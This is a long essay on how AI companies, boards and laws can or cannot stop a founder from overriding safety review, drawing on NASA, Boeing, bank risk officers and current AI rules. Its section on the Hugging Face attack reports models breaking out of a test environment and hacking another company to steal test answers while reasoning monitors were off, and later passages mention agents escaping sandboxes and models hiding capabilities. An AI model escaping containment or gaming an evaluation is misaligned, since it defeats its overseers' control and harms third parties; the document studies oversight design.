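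It is hard to tell whether the reform prevented an accident. NASA flew 22 more shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost none of them. But it had lost only two of the first 113, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA also redesigned the fuel tank and inspected shuttles in orbit, so even a longer run of safe flights wouldn't have shown that the technical authority was the reason.

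An AI company could copy the rule on exceptions without copying NASA's pace. Before a shuttle flight, contractors certified their parts in writing, and senior managers met about two weeks before launch and again the day before. A prompt change doesn't need that much review. Most harmful prompt edits can also be reversed, unlike a shuttle launch, so a quick check beforehand and close monitoring afterwards will often be enough. But restoring an old prompt doesn't undo harm already done to users, and xAI limited image editing only after strangers had seen the altered photographs. A feature like image editing needs more review before launch than a change that makes answers shorter.

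Separate funding is harder to copy at a company with a controlling founder. A NASA program manager ranked well below the administrator, so headquarters could pay and protect someone who said no to the manager. At a founder-controlled company, the safety team's money ultimately comes from the founder, whichever budget it passes through. Some proposals for AI companies try to solve this by placing the reviewers partly outside the company.

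### Boeing's employees and the regulator

Airlines can't fly a new model of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. AI companies have no such certifier, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that having one doesn't guarantee safety. Two of these planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

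The FAA delegates part of its work to employees of the manufacturer, who remain on the company's payroll while acting for the regulator. This gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft in detail, but those people have two loyalties. Business Jet Traveler summarized a House committee's finding that one of these employees raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not report it to the FAA. The concern didn't lead to adequate design changes.

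When Boeing surveyed employees about pressure in November 2016, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation. The committee treated these figures as a sign of problems among the staff who certified aircraft for the FAA, although DeFazio and Larsen described the respondents only as Boeing employees. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on its delegated staff.

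A survey like this measures what people feel, and doesn't show that pressure changed any particular decision. It may also understate the problem, since employees who are afraid to report pressure may be just as afraid to mention it in a company survey. Still, Boeing had a warning nearly two years before the first crash. An AI company could cheaply ask its own testers the same two questions, and its board could ask to see the answers.

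The pressure also reached the regulator. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The FAA also relied on information from Boeing. Boeing officials said at least twice that MCAS didn't belong in the pilots' manual, claiming that it would operate only "way outside of the normal operating envelope", but it activated within the normal range on both flights that crashed.

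According to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the Democratic majority's staff prepared the committee's report. That is a reason to treat its strongest language with some care, but the survey figures come from Boeing itself. Schedules and a valuable product were enough to put pressure on reviewers, even though Boeing had no founder in charge.

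### Leaders' power in small teams

Accident investigations can show how an override led to a disaster but not how often overrides lead to one, because nobody appoints a commission when managers overrule their engineers and the flight goes well. Experiments can compare groups with and without a powerful leader.

Tost, Gino and Larrick ran three studies for *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013). To make some leaders feel powerful, the researchers asked them to write a few sentences about a time when they had power over someone. In the first study, 106 students in 20 teams took part in a computer simulation of climbing Mount Everest. Teammates estimated that leaders who had done the writing exercise talked for 33% of the time, compared with 19% for other leaders, and rated them as less open to ideas. These leaders' teams achieved 59% of their goals, compared with 76% for the other teams.

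In a second experiment, 48 teams of three had to solve a fictional murder. All three members had the same 45 clues, but another eight were split among them, so a team was likely to find the murderer only if members shared what they alone knew. In half of the teams, the person who did the writing exercise also wore a name tag reading "LEADER".

| Who did the writing exercise | Wrote about having power | Wrote about buying groceries |
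|---|---|---|
| Person with the "LEADER" tag | 25% of teams found the murderer | 75% of teams found the murderer |
| Person without the tag | No significant difference between the two topics | No significant difference between the two topics |

Without the tag, people who felt powerful still behaved somewhat more bossily but didn't talk much more. Tost and colleagues concluded that teammates give way to a dominant person who holds an official position. If so, staff stay silent partly out of deference, and a leader can cause this without threatening anyone.

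In the third experiment, 38 teams of four chose a chief financial officer. Some leaders also read that everyone had "something unique to contribute" and that getting everyone's views could be critical. Without this reminder, leaders who felt powerful talked for 35% of the time and other leaders for 24%. With it, the figures were 28% and 26%, a gap too small to treat as a real difference.

Tost and colleagues assigned leaders to the conditions at random, so their experiments can separate cause from correlation better than any study of real chief executives. But the samples were small. The difference in success rates in the murder experiment comes from 24 teams, with three of 12 succeeding in one condition and nine of 12 in the other. Such a large effect from a few written sentences is itself a reason for caution.

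Another reason to want someone else to repeat the work is that Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies (GBH, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies it. The case centers on studies from other papers. The Many Co-Authors project asked all 143 of her coauthors where the data for their joint studies came from, but its organizers haven't vetted the answers.

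If the effect is real, it should matter most when a release decision depends on knowledge spread among several people. A lawyer may know about a rule, a tester about a strange conversation and an engineer about a weak filter. A chief executive who opens the meeting by explaining why the feature must ship may never hear about all three. The experiments can't show how large the effect would be at a real company. It could be larger, because an employee who contradicts a founder may risk a career, while the students risked little by speaking up. It could also be smaller, because a founder has years to learn which colleagues are worth listening to.

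### Founders and company performance

In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), the economists Adams, Almeida and Ferreira studied 336 large American companies from 1992 to 1999. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if he or she had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, or held the top titles alone. They tested whether results at companies with more powerful chief executives were further above or below what the economists would otherwise expect.

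Stock returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, and the evidence was strongest for founders. Adams and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, in which a group makes fewer extreme decisions because its members' mistakes partly cancel out.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Say an executive wrongly approves 20% of bad changes and correctly approves 80% of good ones. If two executives judge independently and both must approve, then:

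bad changes approved = 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

good changes approved = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

The second executive blocks most of the bad changes but also some good ones. This protection depends on the second executive's independent judgment. If that executive only guesses what the first one wants, the company still approves 20% of the bad changes, and the second signature makes the process look safer.

The link between power and variable results could have other causes. Founders tend to run younger companies in less settled industries, where results would vary widely under any chief executive. Adams and colleagues checked for several such explanations and concluded that their findings were "consistent with causation running from power to performance", which is weaker than showing that power caused the variation. Their sample also includes only companies that were among the 500 largest in 1998, so it omits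 founders whose companies had collapsed by then.

More variable results aren't necessarily worse. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (2009), found that an investor who held shares in large American companies led by their founders from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year. After he accounted for differences in the companies, the executives and their industries, the advantage was still 4.4% a year. These companies also spent more on research. Some of the advantage may come from selection, because boards replace many founders who do badly, so those who remain are disproportionately good.

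Some evidence also favors powerful chief executives in general. Zheng, an economist at Oxford, found that boards dismiss them less often in uncertain times, but that their companies perform better and they are not paid more. Zheng suggests that they act faster and are more willing to share information with their boards. However, OpenAI directors complained in 2023 that Altman withheld information from them, so a chief executive with power over the staff doesn't necessarily keep the board informed. Speed is a stronger argument for AI companies, since someone has to be able to quickly switch off a chatbot that starts praising Hitler.

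Chief executives may also matter less than their admirers and critics think. *Do we overestimate impact CEOs on company performance* (Board Agenda, 2021) describes research by Arturo Bris and Maryam Zargari, who concluded that chief executives explain only around 2% of the variation in stock returns.

All these studies measure leaders by what happened to the company, usually to its shares. This is a poor measure of whether a leader weakened release review, because the people harmed by an AI model are often not the company's shareholders. A founder's bold decision could count as a success in Fahlenbrach's data and still be one that a safety reviewer should have stopped. The studies are more useful for what they suggest about the size of mistakes. When one person can approve a change that reaches everyone in minutes, more of that person's decisions, both good and bad, will take effect uncorrected.

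### Risk officers at banks

Studies of banks come closest to a statistical test of strong internal reviewers. A bank's traders and lenders want to take profitable risks, and its risk managers are supposed to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) scored the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. The score was based partly on whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's.

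Banks that scored higher in 2006, before the financial crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008. In the final version of the study, published in 2013 and covering 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with higher scores had less tail risk, meaning exposure to rare, very large losses. These banks also had fewer bad loans during the crisis and higher returns on assets over the whole period.

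Those higher returns count against the idea that a strong reviewer must make a company less successful. But a careful bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and lend cautiously, in which case the officer would get credit for the bank's general caution. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks. They also allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risks had led it to change its controls. They couldn't fully rule out that a change of attitude among a bank's leaders had both strengthened the risk officer and reduced risky lending.

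That remaining doubt matters for AI companies, because a chief executive who appoints a strong reviewer in a cautious year can weaken the position in a more ambitious year. Banks also have supervisors who can object, and they may lose their own money if they ignore a risk officer, whereas an AI company that ignores its safety team may lose nothing for months while its users bear the harm. There are too few large AI companies to repeat the study on them. Even so, the finding gives some support to judging a safety team by its rank, pay and independence, which outsiders can check, rather than by the number of tests it has run.

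### Management override in auditing

In auditing standards, "management override of controls" is the risk that the people in charge will get around a company's controls. The term covers more than overruling a reviewer. A finance director who enters false sales without asking anyone has also overridden the controls, though in a release review the same behavior would be a bypass.

International Standard on Auditing 240, the main international standard on fraud, requires auditors to treat this as a serious risk at every company, including those whose managers seem honest. The reasoning is that controls which work well against ordinary staff may not bind the managers who run them. An auditor therefore can't just confirm that the controls exist. The standard also requires three kinds of checks:

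- testing entries in the accounts, especially unusual ones;
- looking for bias in managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay;
- asking whether large, unusual transactions have a real business purpose.

Auditors look for accounting entries made late at night, just before a deadline, or by someone who doesn't normally make them. An AI company could search the records of its live prompts, filters and feature switches in the same way. This search would have flagged the early-morning edit behind Grok's "white genocide" replies. It takes little work, doesn't slow down ordinary changes, and works even when nobody knows in advance what a dangerous edit will look like.

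However, it would find the change only after users had received it, and only if the person who made the change couldn't alter the record. An outside auditor can also refuse to approve a company's accounts, which investors would notice, but nobody has an equivalent power over a chatbot's instructions. A clean record is also weaker evidence when the chief executive wants the change, because a subordinate can approve it during office hours and leave nothing unusual to find.

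## Boards and laws that can stop a release today

Only a few bodies can formally stop an AI company from releasing a model that its chief executive wants to ship. A committee of directors at OpenAI can, and it has formally asked for a delay at least twice. Anthropic's directors and the European Commission could also stop a release. At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive controls the election of the directors who would have to stop the release.

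Most of the rules behind these powers deal with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Few clearly cover a chatbot's political answers or a sexual-content feature.

### Who decides at each company

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Who chooses that body | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Company leaders | Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Two formal requests for a delay |
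| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft risk reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority | None known |
| Google | Testers outside the development team | Senior leaders, plus a governance body for dangerous models | Alphabet's board | Shareholders, with 52.7% of votes held by Page and Brin | None known |
| Meta | Safety and policy staff | Product executives and Zuckerberg | Board, on paper | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of votes | None known |
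| SpaceX | xAI's testers | Unclear | Board, on paper | Musk, with about 82.4% of votes | None known |

Google's governance body can refuse to release a dangerous model, but its members work for the company whose models they judge, and its decisions don't need approval from anyone outside Google.

Meta's chatbots are also subject to the New Mexico judge's order, which neither Zuckerberg nor the board can lift. xAI has described its own review without naming anyone who approves a release or could refuse Musk.

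### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. In May 2024 the board added a Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI said in February 2025 that this committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. Altman was initially a member but stepped down in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 the committee's four members were its chair, Zico Kolter, and three people who also sat on OpenAI's board, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led U.S. Cyber Command.

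The committee gained stronger legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A charity controlled the business, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan, and OpenAI made promises to both. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

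- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the for-profit company. The chair may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly receive.
- A contract gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
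- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.

The power to go beyond the thresholds matters most for ordinary chatbots. The committee could use it today to stop an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users, if someone told the committee about the testers' doubts.

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell reporters whether the committee had ever halted a release. The following May, he testified in Musk v. Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups. He reportedly also said that the committee's questions and requests for data had delayed other models, and that nobody had objected.

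This is good evidence that the committee does more than read reports. But the quoted testimony leaves out which models were delayed, why, and for how long. OpenAI's leaders may have accepted the requests because they respected the committee, or because the delays did the company little harm. There is also no public example of the committee insisting on a delay after Altman objected.

OpenAI could also weaken the committee without breaking its promises. It must notify California's attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require the attorney general's consent. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the reorganization but doesn't set a term. The contract that contains the approval right isn't public, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". If OpenAI defined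 the phrase narrowly, it could keep many decisions away from the committee without formally changing the committee's powers.

The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they probably depend on the company for most of what they know. OpenAI's board had the same weakness in 2022, when the directors learned about the missed review in India from an employee. Kolter's right to attend meetings helps, but only with matters that reach the company's board.

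Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the for-profit board. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had one year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not on the for-profit board. In September 2026, Kolter was still the only one who wasn't. Paul Christiano's later appointment would meet the requirement if Christiano serves only on the nonprofit's board.

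### Anthropic's scaling officer and trust

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is good enough and whether release plans can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report and the decision afterwards.

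The officer's duties include approving release decisions, so a release should not go ahead if the officer refuses. The policy doesn't explain what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to co-founder Jared Kaplan. A co-founder may find it easier to refuse the chief executive than a junior employee would, but is also less independent of the other people who built the company.

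The board and the Trust must both approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on what it calls marginal risk, the argument that releasing a model is acceptable because rivals' models already create much of the same danger. Any company under competitive pressure could make this argument, so it makes sense to require extra approval. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether Anthropic has relied on it heavily.

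Anthropic has also loosened the standard these people apply. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the new risk reports let Anthropic say that danger across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

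The policy has gone through five versions in 2026. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At least one of the changes strengthened oversight. The April 29 version let the Trust request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

The Trust usually has no direct say in a release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They don't approve individual changes to filters or to what Claude refuses. If they disliked a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them, which would probably take too long to stop a launch planned for the next day.

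In early October 2026, the Trust's appointees did not hold a majority on Anthropic's board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the board had seven seats and the Trust chose the directors for four of them, but one of those four had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. As chief executive, Amodei could break ties, so he would have won a vote that split along those lines unless he had a conflict of interest. Anthropic may have changed this rule or filled the seat since it listed its shares in November.

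KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic also has a board committee on safety and risk, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. That doesn't mean the committee can stop a release. Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggested that investors test whether the authority to pause a release still holds if the company misses a revenue target. No public case has yet shown whether it does.

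### California's SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

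The law doesn't require a company to get anyone's permission to release a model. Each company writes its own framework, which must address "catastrophic risk". This is the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

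The first public accusation under SB 53 came a few weeks later. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards at that level in case a model deceives its developers or hides what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

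OpenAI denied breaking the law. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods, which it said this model hadn't shown. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

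Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it published with the model. Even if that reading was right, a company that interprets its own rule at launch can easily choose the interpretation that allows the launch.

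OpenAI says the model went through its full review, and nobody has said that a reviewer objected. The dispute is about whether the reviewers applied the right standard. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework, which remains in effect. The newer document omits the promise to stop further development when a model reaches the "critical" level in certain areas. It also allows OpenAI to seek outside input on its tests, while the Preparedness Framework commits it to working with outsiders.

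If the state enforces only the newer document, OpenAI could break the older promises without a penalty under SB 53. That might explain why Nolan in February described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. No court has settled the question. OpenAI also had an understandable reason to separate the two documents, since fining companies for breaking ambitious promises encourages them to promise less.

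### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of them was unreleased, so the question of whether reviewers had approved it for users didn't arise.

The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to stop developing any model with "critical" cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a model involved in the attack had probably reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Johnston acknowledged that the definition of "critical" was vague enough to dispute. OpenAI didn't answer questions about the level. It called the attack "an unprecedented incident"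 and promised a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

Not For Private Gain summarizes details that OpenAI published later, which suggest that people had chances to intervene. On June 27, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. These details don't show Altman or another executive overruling the responders.

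It isn't known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier signs. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as release, so it may have had the authority to stop the tests. But part-time directors can't intervene in a problem that develops over ten days unless employees know when to alert them.

OpenAI later acknowledged that its next model, Astra, might have critical cyber abilities. It paused some training and testing, and announced on August 18 that it would add safeguards and update the framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for inventing the safeguards when it already needed them. Still, the framework had some effect, since OpenAI slowed down a valuable project. OpenAI has since released the Astra models.

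### David Robinson's resignation and whistleblower law

By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson spoke publicly and knew the safety reports firsthand, so the criticism deserves more weight than an anonymous remark. But criticism of the culture doesn't show that a particular release went ahead over a reviewer's objection.

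SB 53 protects employees who raise such concerns while still at the company, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for telling its managers or the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for these reports and share them with officers and directors at least quarterly. The company doesn't have to share a report with an officer it accuses, so an employee can report the chief executive to the board anonymously.

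These protections are as narrow in subject as the rest of the law, so they usually wouldn't cover a reviewer who complains that a chatbot has become politically slanted. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law, so it could protect a reviewer who reports that a sexual-content feature produced images of child abuse.

Anthropic has its own reporting process, with more than one recipient. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, although the board gets quarterly updates on all reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

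### New York, federal preemption and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act came closer to letting the state stop a release. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53, which has no such ban. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

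Federal officials have tried to limit state laws like these. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and in October 2026 proposals to override some of these laws were still circulating in Congress.

The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which has required makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped test environments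 and hacked other systems.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter requires a company to assign people to oversee risk, such as a committee of the board, and to make particular managers responsible for controlling it. Others must monitor those managers or check independently that these arrangements work. The company must give all of them enough money, staff and access to information.

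This resembles the strong risk officers in the studies of banks. But a company can follow the code without giving the person who monitors risk the power to stop the chief executive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, although the Act still applies to it.

### A political prompt edit and a sexual-content feature

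Suppose a chief executive has someone add a line to a chatbot's system prompt so that its answers on immigration favor one party. Later the company launches explicit role-play for adults, with age checks that some teenagers get past.

| Rule | Political prompt edit | Sexual role-play |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's committee | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Anthropic's policy | Not covered | Not covered |
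| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as harmful manipulation | Possibly, as a risk to health or basic rights |
| Consumer and child protection laws | Only if the company misled customers | Covered, mostly after release |

OpenAI's committee could most easily review the role-play feature. The company promised California that it would keep reducing risks to teenagers, and the committee may halt a release even when the model poses no catastrophic danger. The prompt edit would reach the committee only if OpenAI treated political bias as a safety issue and someone thought a one-line change was worth reporting.

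Anthropic limits its policy to threats such as human extinction or the destabilization of global systems, and deals with other harms through separate rules and research. Once its models can automate AI research, Anthropic intends to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for training data or processes that conflict with Claude's constitution, the published document that describes how the model should behave. This might still catch a political slant that an executive introduced through training, but perhaps not one added to a system prompt.

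Anthropic also recommends that companies with such models restrict the ability of every insider, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around internal rules on using them. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic hasn't committed to following it if other companies don't. It addresses catastrophic misuse, so it wouldn't settle whether a chief executive may change what a chatbot tells voters.

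SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't cover either change because neither would plausibly kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars of damage in the ways the laws describe. In addition, most safety frameworks test what a model can do. A prompt edit can greatly change what the model tells users without making it more capable, so it crosses no threshold.

The European code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must always assess. This means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior on a large scale, which could include a hidden instruction to favor one party. A single slanted answer or an openly partisan chatbot would fit that description much less well. The role-play feature isn't among the four risks, but companies must also look for other widespread harms, including harms to public health and basic rights.

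American governments have limited power over the political edit because the Constitution protects political speech, probably including much of what a company chooses to have its chatbot say. A state could still act if the company advertised the chatbot as neutral while secretly slanting it. Since July 2025, federal agencies have been under orders to buy only language models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality, but those orders don't restrict what a company offers the public.

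Several laws cover sexual content, but the state cases against Grok's makers and Meta began only after the products were in use. SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, sets duties in advance and took effect in January 2026. A company must take reasonable steps to keep its chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. That duty applies only to users the company knows are minors, so it may not protect a 15-year-old whom age-checking software has classified as an adult.

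## Proposals for review that a chief executive cannot override

Today's boards and laws would mostly miss a political edit to a chatbot's system prompt. Several proposals would subject such changes to review or make it harder for one person to make them alone. To compare them, suppose that at 11 p.m. a founder who is also chief executive sees the company's chatbot quote a newspaper's criticism of the company. The founder texts an engineer a new line for the prompt, "Treat press criticism of this company as unreliable", and wants it live by midnight.

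At other times, the same founder might have a good reason to hurry. If the chatbot suddenly starts insulting users, someone should restore the previous day's prompt at once. A useful design has to stop, delay or at least record the midnight edit while allowing an emergency rollback.

| Design | Who appoints and pays the reviewers | Who can dismiss them | The midnight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and legal staff | Management | Management | Goes live, perhaps after an argument |
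| Internal audit | The board, with the company's money | The board | Goes live, and auditors may find it later |
| Separately funded safety authority | A body outside management, with money set aside in advance | The same body | Waits for a reviewer, if the authority covers the subject |
| Two approvals for every edit | Management | Management, unless the board must agree | Stops if the second person refuses |
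| Written override | Depends on who the reviewers are | Depends on who the reviewers are | Goes live with the founder's signature on record |
| Licensed outside evaluators | The company, choosing among licensed firms | Probably the company, and the government can revoke a license | Goes live unnoticed |
| Audits for hidden loyalty | Not settled | Not settled | Goes live, unless the auditors also read prompts |

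### Three lines of defense

Banks commonly divide risk management among three groups, an arrangement called three lines of defense. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI describes how AI companies could adopt it. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and a research lead or product manager is responsible for the risks of a particular model. The second line is the risk managers and lawyers who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

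Under this arrangement, the founder's change would be live by midnight. The first two lines are both part of management, so everyone who might object within the hour works for the founder. The second line can challenge a decision but cannot stop it on its own. A rollback would go through just as easily.

The arrangement would help more with risks that nobody is responsible for. X's safety staff struggled to work out which xAI team to contact about sexual images. With three lines in place, a specific manager would have been responsible for the risks of image editing, and the safety staff would have known whom to contact.

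Adding reviewers can also backfire. Schuett discusses the criticism that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really in charge. This may have happened with Meta's content standards, which lawyers, policy staff and engineers all approved. Other critics argue that second-line staff often work too closely with the people chasing profits and know too little to challenge them.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

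### Internal audit that reports to the board

Part-time directors depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes giving directors their own source of information. Internal auditors work inside the company but report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises it on how reliable that assessment is.

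The auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, interview staff, and check whether the company follows its safety framework. They could also take reports from whistleblowers. In one of Schuett's examples, an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which would take the case to the board.

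Schuett thought it was hard to say whether an internal auditor would have changed anything when OpenAI's board fired Altman. An auditor could at least have compared the Deployment Safety Board's decisions with what Altman told the directors, as Toner did on her own.

Internal auditors don't approve changes, so they wouldn't stop either the midnight edit or the rollback. If they checked the prompt records every three months, they might not see the founder's line until it had affected millions of answers. Checking more often would help but would take more of everyone's time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this as a trade-off between keeping audits relevant and avoiding too much friction. It describes a similar trade-off in staffing between protecting secrets and preserving independence.

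The most serious objection to internal audit is that executives can capture it. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. A founder might share secrets only with friendly auditors, or hint that a critical one has no future at the company. Schuett recommends also using outside auditors, whose careers don't depend on the company, although they may still want its business.

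This objection is partly right, though internal audit seems to do some good elsewhere. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But these are only perceptions, and at Meta or SpaceX the auditors would report to directors whose election the founder controls.

### A safety authority with its own money

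After the Columbia accident, NASA gave the power to waive safety requirements to engineers whom the shuttle program didn't pay. An AI company could similarly put several years of safety funding into an account that the chief executive can't control. A body outside management would control the money and appoint the head of the review authority. At OpenAI, the OpenAI Foundation could fill this role.

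Suppose the authority's rules require its consent for any instruction about how the chatbot treats criticism of the company. The engineer would have to call the reviewer on duty, who could refuse, and the founder couldn't respond by cutting the reviewer's pay. If the rules covered only catastrophic risks, the edit would go live without the authority's review. The authority's independence therefore does little to prevent changes that its rules don't cover.

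The authority would also need enough people to answer requests at 11 p.m. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty takes at least five people working 40 hours each, not counting holidays. For most of 2025, xAI's whole AI safety team reportedly had two or three people. A large company can afford five salaries, but a small one might have to share reviewers with other companies or ban nonurgent edits at night.

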